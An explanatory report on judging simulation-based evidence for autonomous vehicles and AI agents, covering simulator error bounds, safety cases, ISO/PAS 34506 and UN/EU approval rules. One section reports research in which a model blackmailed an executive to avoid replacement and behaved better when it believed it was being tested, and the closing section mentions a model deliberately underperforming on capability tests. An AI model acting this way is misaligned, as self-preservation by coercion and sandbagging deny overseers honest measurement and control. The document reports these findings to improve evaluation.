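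The simulating model made the world too easy when it chose events on its own. In an early version, an agent taped light strips inside card tubes, a design it had never tested, and every lamp worked. When the model chose the workers' mistakes, all nine were late reports or short detours. Ahmed and Khalil therefore used ordinary code to draw the mistakes at random, at rates based on the real chats.

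They also derived a limit on how far the simulator's errors can shift an agent's average score:

|real average − simulated average| ≤ R × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H)

R is the highest possible score, and H is the number of steps. Each ε is the simulator's error at one step, meaning the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of anything that could happen next. The formula averages each error over the situations this agent reaches in the real world, so a badly simulated shop doesn't matter if the agent never goes there.

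If R is 20 lamps and a trial has 200 steps, an average error of 0.1 percent per step limits the difference to 4 lamps. At 0.5 percent, the limit is 20 lamps, which equals R and is therefore uninformative. Ahmed and Khalil did not estimate the errors, so they give no numerical guarantee for Memphis.

The researchers measured how much of the simulation was based on things the workers had dealt with. Among entries in the simulator's log that named a business, 67.3 percent named only businesses from the real attempt. The figure was 75.1 percent when the agent had a one-page hint about where to buy parts and who could wire them. Both figures overstate how much of the simulation was based on the real attempt, because they count mentions instead of decisions and because some details of the real businesses were guesses.

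Another copy of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic language model, audited each trial against the file of facts given to the simulator. In the final ten trials, it found only one in which an error plausibly changed the number of lamps. But the file was wrong about punctuality. Real technicians missed a promised time in three cases out of five, while the simulated ones who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promises. The audits couldn't catch this because the simulator had followed its file. Ahmed and Khalil found it only by comparing simulated rates with real ones. They estimate that the error added 0.04 to 2.3 lamps to each trial with the hint, depending on how long the delays would have been.

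With the hint, Sol's average rose from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps delivered per trial, and Opus's rose from 2.2 to 4.6. Sol often repeated mistakes it had made in reality, such as buying too few stands, which suggests that the simulation kept some of what made the task hard. But the resemblance is partly built in, because the simulation made stands scarce based on their scarcity in Cairo. Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge they can't show whether an agent that scores well in Memphis would also manage real people well. Opus also relied more than Sol on businesses that the real workers never dealt with, so the simulator may be less accurate for one agent than for another.

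### Agents that recognise a test

Even a perfect simulator can give false confidence if the agent behaves better when it believes it is in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline.

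Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) links a model's belief about whether it is being tested to its behaviour. In a staged office scenario, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1 percent of runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs where it said it was in a test. These figures don't prove that the belief caused the difference, because whatever made a run seem real may also have made blackmail more likely. Schoen and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They altered the statements about being tested in models' reasoning, and found that awareness of a test reduced covert misbehaviour. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

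Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5 percent of the runs it believes are tests and 50 percent of the runs it believes are real, and it recognises 80 percent of tests. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14 percent. If the agent always recognises real use, the true rate is 50 percent, and more tests of the same kind will only make the 14 percent estimate more precise.

### ISO/PAS 34506

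Regulators who receive simulated evidence need a way to judge the simulator. UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 require makers of automated vehicles to combine virtual, track and real-world tests and to show that their test environments are credible. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported on 5 November 2026 that ISO/PAS 34506:2026 gives manufacturers and authorities a common method for establishing that credibility. The document can support an application under Regulation 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements.

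ISO (2026) lists the publication date as 7 October. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, which requires less international agreement than a full standard. The document sets out criteria and procedures for qualifying a whole virtual test environment, whether or not the vehicle's actions affect what it meets next. It doesn't cover the validation of individual models, such as a simulated camera, or the performance of the driving system. In its description of the draft, ISO gives all-software set-ups as examples and says the scheme may extend to tests with real hardware or a real vehicle.

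The scheme covers evidence of credibility at three levels: how the simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. The braking team's evidence might consist of a comparison between simulated and measured stopping distances, a record of changes to the simulator and checks on them, and a reason why the simulator suits tests in heavy rain.

The project's two leaders had already worked on the first level. In *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification* (2022), Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues developed a way to measure how well virtual results represent real ones and checked it against physical tests at Transport Canada's test track. Their method accounts for the test's purpose and the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

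A credibility scheme is limited by the evidence behind it. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), which appeared before the ISO document, compares five earlier approaches and finds that they rely largely on what developers report about their own models. Independent checks are especially difficult when an outside supplier provides a model and the carmaker can't share its test data. Qualification also covers only the conditions in which someone compared the simulator with real tests. If the braking team's track tests all took place on dry asphalt in daylight, they would not show that the simulator is right about the collision at night in heavy rain.

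## When is the evidence strong enough for a requirement or hazard argument?

Suppose the braking team has repaired the faults it found, checked its simulator on wet roads, and then run 300 random encounters on the final software without a failure. The team could use those runs in three claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Assumptions | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
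| Scenario claim: the car met its requirements in the tested scenarios | Logs of the runs | The pass/fail check works, and the team will release the software it tested | A collision that the check missed |
| Failure-rate claim: the car fails in fewer than 1 percent of encounters in this city | 300 clean random runs | Independent draws, the right operating distribution and an accurate simulator | Real encounters that are harder than the simulated mix |
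| Risk claim: the risk from late braking is acceptable | A failure rate, plus data on how often encounters happen and how much harm failures do | An agreed limit on risk, and everything that the failure-rate claim assumes | A way of causing harm that nobody considered |

The scenario claim is the easiest to defend because it covers only what happened in the tests. It is most informative when someone outside the team picked the scenarios, as in a driving test. The risk claim is the one that matters to the public, and much of the evidence for it must come from outside the simulator.

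### Choosing an acceptance criterion

The risk claim needs an acceptance criterion, which developers usually base on human driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. It defines risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, based on EU accident data. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

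Showing this with 95 percent confidence by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving day and night would need almost three and a half years. Under the regulation, manufacturers are therefore expected to use their acceptance criteria to derive validation targets that they can test before release.

"No worse than human drivers" also doesn't specify which drivers. An average over all drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The regulation lists data on "competently and carefully driven" vehicles among the sources for a criterion, and using careful drivers as the baseline gives a stricter limit than using the average.

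An overall average can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill eight vehicle occupants and two pedestrians a year, while automated vehicles doing the same driving would kill four of each. Total deaths fall from ten to eight, but pedestrian deaths double. The European Commission asks manufacturers to compare automated vehicles with manual driving both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The automated fleet would pass the overall comparison but fail the one for pedestrians.

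### A safety case for late braking

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes such arguments as trees. The main claim is at the top, argument steps break it into smaller claims, and evidence supports the claims at the bottom.

The braking team's case starts from the hazard of braking too late, or not at all, for a pedestrian. Suppose the cars are fully automated, so no driver can brake instead, and the company adopts the limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. It estimates that a pedestrian enters a car's path once in 100 hours and that one failure in 20 is fatal. If p is the failure rate per encounter, the number of deaths per hour is

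p × 1/100 × 1/20 = p/2,000

To stay below 10⁻⁷, p must be below 1 in 5,000. The argument then needs these steps:

| Claim | Main evidence | Can simulated runs support it? |
|---|---|---|
| One death in ten million hours is acceptable | Agreement with the regulator | No |
| A pedestrian enters the car's path at most once in 100 hours | Recorded driving | No |
| At most one failure in 20 is fatal | Accident records and simulated impact speeds | Partly |
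| The random scenarios match real encounters in the city | Recorded driving | No |
| The car fails in fewer than 1 in 5,000 simulated encounters | About 15,000 clean random runs | Yes |
| The car would also pass on the street where it passes in simulation | Track and road tests | No |
| The pass/fail check detects late braking | Review, and runs with planted failures | Partly |
| The company releases the software it tested | Build records | No |

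The team's 300 clean runs support an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate, which is 50 times the allowed limit. One simulator could complete the 15,000 runs needed in about 52 days, so collecting enough runs may not be the hardest step. If the simulator couldn't reproduce failures that happen in one real encounter out of 1,000, the car's failure rate would be five times the limit, and no number of simulated runs would reveal it.

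This calculation also uses the whole risk allowance for one hazard. If the company set aside only a tenth of the allowance for late braking, the limit would fall to 1 in 50,000 and the team would need about 150,000 clean runs.

The argument needs a separate branch for needless braking, because a car that stopped for every shadow would do very well in a case that considered only late braking.

### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

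ISO 21448, the standard behind the test-distance formula, sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For the braking system before its repair, the four areas might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Someone walks across an open road in daylight, and the car stops | Someone runs out from a blocked view at night in heavy rain, and the car hits them |
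| Unknown | An untried scenario that the car would handle | An untried scenario in which the car would hit someone |

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, summarise the standard's requirements for developers, who first look for triggering conditions, such as heavy rain at night, that expose a weakness in the system. They then verify that the system handles the known hazards and validate it against unknown ones, for example with randomised simulations. The remaining risk must be below an acceptable level.

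A discovery run by the braking team can move a scenario from unknown to known, but the risk on the road stays the same until the team repairs the fault or keeps the car out of those conditions. Isolation runs show how far a known hazard extends. Random runs can put an upper bound on how often the remaining hazards occur, even if nobody can describe them.

Meeting the limit may not be enough. Hodge and colleagues connect the standard with the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a developer keeps reducing risk until the next improvement would cost far more than its safety benefit is worth. For example, a company whose risk is already below the limit would still have to fix a dangerous fault if an engineer could repair it in an afternoon.

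### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't justify the claim, for example because the team tested an older version of the software. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a collision on the test track in a scenario that the car passed in simulation.

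Assurance 2.0 is a proposed framework in which developers search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case, as systematically as they search for hazards, and record how they dealt with each one. They aim for an "indefeasible" case, in which they have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They don't have to be certain. For example, the braking team could accept that nobody has checked its simulator in snow, provided that the car won't drive in snow.

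Under the framework, the smaller claims must also guarantee the larger one if they are true. Suppose the team argues that late braking is under control because the car copes with darkness, rain and blocked views. This follows only if nothing else causes late braking, so the case needs a further claim that the list is complete, with its own evidence. If the team has no such evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping the unsupported claim visible in the case as a reminder of the gap.

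To weigh evidence, they compare how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they discuss is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where e is the evidence and c the claim. It is close to 1 for strong evidence, zero for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose the braking team wants to know whether its failure rate is 0.1 percent or 1 percent. The chance of 300 random runs without a failure is 74 percent at the lower rate and 5 percent at the higher, so the measure is 0.88. Now suppose the car instead passes the 20 scenarios engineers used to design the repair. The chance of that might be 98 percent if the repair works everywhere and 90 percent if it works only in those scenarios. The measure is then 0.04, so these 20 passes are almost no evidence that the repair works elsewhere.

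For most claims, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend rough judgements of low, medium or high instead of calculated values. Even a rough comparison makes the developer ask whether a faulty system would have produced the same evidence.

### Putting a number on confidence

Other researchers want to give each part of a case a numerical confidence and combine these into a confidence in the whole case. The result depends heavily on how the doubts are related, which a team seldom knows. Suppose a case needs ten claims and the team is 95 percent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the team can be about 60 percent confident that all ten claims are true. If the only doubt is a single mistake that would make all ten false, it can be 95 percent confident. If at most one claim could be false at a time, it can be 50 percent confident.

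*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. All 19 relied on review, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system.

Thirteen had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive one. The critics doubted that the results were trustworthy, and one expected trouble explaining to a regulator where a figure of 86 percent came from. The supporter found that experts gave more useful judgements when they had a provisional number to react to. Diemert and colleagues also cite earlier researchers who tried to reproduce published examples of these methods and mostly failed or got implausible results.

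Of the 13 critics, 11 knew of numerical methods but had never used one on a real system, so the interviews are better evidence that critics distrust these methods than that the methods fail in practice. The criticism also applies to some numbers more than others. The 95 percent confidence from 299 clean runs has an exact meaning, and anyone can check the calculation. Combining it with an engineer's 90 percent belief in the simulator gives a figure that is much harder to interpret or check.

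One participant reported that looking for defeaters revealed about 25 problems that the organisation's earlier safety cases had missed, about a dozen of which were hard to fix. But participants had no clear rule for when to stop looking. Testers face the same difficulty when a search finds no new failures.

Ecologists' methods could also give a rough estimate of how many doubts reviewers have missed. If two reviewers work separately and each raise ten doubts, with only two in common, the standard estimate is 10 × 10/2 = 50 doubts in total. They have found 18, so about 32 remain. This assumes all doubts are equally easy to spot. If some are obvious and others are obscure, the real total is probably higher.

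### How companies decide

*In the Driver's Seat*, published in July 2026, covers only automated driving and includes one practitioner from each of nine companies in six countries. They judged whether testing was sufficient by combining requirements, measured results, benchmarks and engineering judgement, and had no universal threshold. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* has a broader scope, covering several industries.

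Practitioners used different mixes of criteria to judge whether they had tested enough. One compared results with requirements the team had set before testing. Another described releasing a system in stages, each with a mileage target. A third treated certification scenarios as the minimum and human driving statistics as a higher standard. Two relied partly on experience when it was unclear whether testing was sufficient, and two said that time and resources also affected how much they tested.

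One of the nine organised evidence into a formal safety case but still found it hard to decide what "safe enough" meant. Nobody reported a generally effective way to set acceptance criteria or argue that a system based on machine learning is safe.

The researchers recruited seven of the nine through their own contacts, and they did not inspect the companies' records. The interviews therefore show what some companies do, but not how common each practice is.

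Some engineering judgement is unavoidable because no formula can determine how much risk is acceptable. That judgement is easier to defend when a team writes down its criteria for sufficient evidence before seeing the results. If the team sets them afterwards, with a release date approaching, it can easily find a reason to accept the runs it already has.

### An independent driving test

Outside testers could apply the same criteria to every company. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose an assessment that needs no access to a vehicle's software. Its first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving-licence exam. For a skill such as responding to a car that cuts in, the testers:

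1. collect real examples to learn the usual speeds and distances;
2. rate possible cases by how hard the vehicle must brake to avoid a collision;
3. leave out trivial cases and those where a collision is unavoidable;
4. sample the rest, more densely where they are harder;
5. run each case three times, and fail the vehicle on that skill if any run ends in a collision.

A vehicle that fails one skill fails the whole test.

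Liu and colleagues attach a confidence level to a pass, set at 95 percent in their trial. This does not mean the same as the 95 percent in a clean-run calculation. They assume that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, but over a smaller range when the case is harder. For the cut-in skill, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. Passing the sampled cases can't confirm that assumption, and a fault that appears only at one particular distance would make it false.

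*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial. The driving software Autoware.Universe passed six of 14 skills in simulation. The table shows five of them.

| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
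| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Respond to an oncoming car in the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |

The rule treats seven collisions in 273 left-turn runs the same as collisions in most runs. That makes sense for a minimum standard, but a developer tracking improvement also needs the collision percentages.

A car can also pass a test without driving well. Autoware passed the cut-in skill but over-reacted in 81 percent of runs. Liu and colleagues report caution separately from the pass/fail result, and in Part I they warn that braking harder or earlier than other drivers expect can cause rear-end crashes. For the braking team, such a pass would support the argument about late braking but not the one about needless braking.

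The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate. The vehicle drives through simulated traffic in which other drivers sometimes make mistakes, such as failing to notice a nearby car. The program makes dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, then corrects for this by importance sampling. After about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was about three per 1,000 miles, compared with three per million miles for human drivers.

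Several details make the exact ratio uncertain. The simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real ones in Michigan, 2.93 times per million miles compared with 3.00. But the researchers had adjusted the simulated mistakes to match crash statistics, which partly explains the agreement. The simulation also counted impacts below 5 miles per hour, which human drivers may not always report. Finally, the researchers gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so it couldn't crash by failing to detect one.

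The claim that Autoware is as safe as a human driver still fails, because a rate 1,000 times the benchmark would be far too high even if the simulation were wrong by a factor of ten. If a vehicle's simulated rate were slightly better than that of human drivers, the simulation would have to be much more accurate to support the same claim.

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software, version 12.5.5, on a real track. The car passed all ten cases, five for each of two skills. Even if the cases had been drawn at random, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent. The researchers describe these tests as a demonstration that the method works on a track.

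### What the UN and EU rules require

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). In March, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (forum session reports, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

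The rules include UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires the three kinds of test, a comprehensive safety case, and monitoring and reporting after release. Under this approach, a manufacturer has to justify how many simulated runs it uses instead of meeting a fixed quota.

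The EU regulation is more specific about simulation. Manufacturers may use it, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage, but approval may not rest on simulation alone. The authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. A manufacturer that relies on a simulator must provide evidence of five properties:

- capability: what the simulator can do, and the risks of using it;
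- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data;
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound;
- usability: what training and experience its users need;
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions.

The manufacturer must also keep every simulator version it used for certification, trace each result to its set-up and be able to replay random runs exactly. It has to justify how much difference between simulated and real results it will tolerate. The assessment then limits what the simulator may be used for.

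Some of the regulation's driving requirements closely match the braking example. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. In the braking team's original collision, the car slowed from 40 km/h to about 22 km/h, a reduction of about 18 km/h, so it would narrowly have failed the second requirement. A separate test checks that the vehicle doesn't make an emergency stop for a harmless object such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

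Passing these tests supports a scenario claim. For untested conditions, the manufacturer must show the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control. The manufacturer also stays responsible for the vehicle's safety after approval. These provisions date from 2022. A March 2026 amendment added detailed requirements for automated valet parking, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for Automated Valet Parking*.

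### Safety cases for advanced AI models

In 2024, researchers at the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, published a template that adapts safety cases to advanced AI models. A developer can use it to argue that a model lacks the skills to be dangerous in cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways the model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks that require the same skills, and shows that the model can't do them.

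In this argument, a failed task counts as evidence of safety, so a broken test can make a model look safe. For example, the model will fail every task if a software bug stops it from running commands. Testers can guard against this by having a skilled person, or a more capable model, complete the tasks in the same set-up. The argument also fails if the model could succeed with better tools, or if it recognises the test and deliberately does badly.

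The acceptance criterion also has to state how many attempts it allows, because an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. If a model fails all 40 tasks drawn independently at random from a defined set, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that it would succeed at fewer than about 7 percent of tasks in that set. But even a 1 percent chance of success per attempt gives a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Once a model can do the tasks reliably, the developer needs a different argument, for example that its safeguards prevent misuse.
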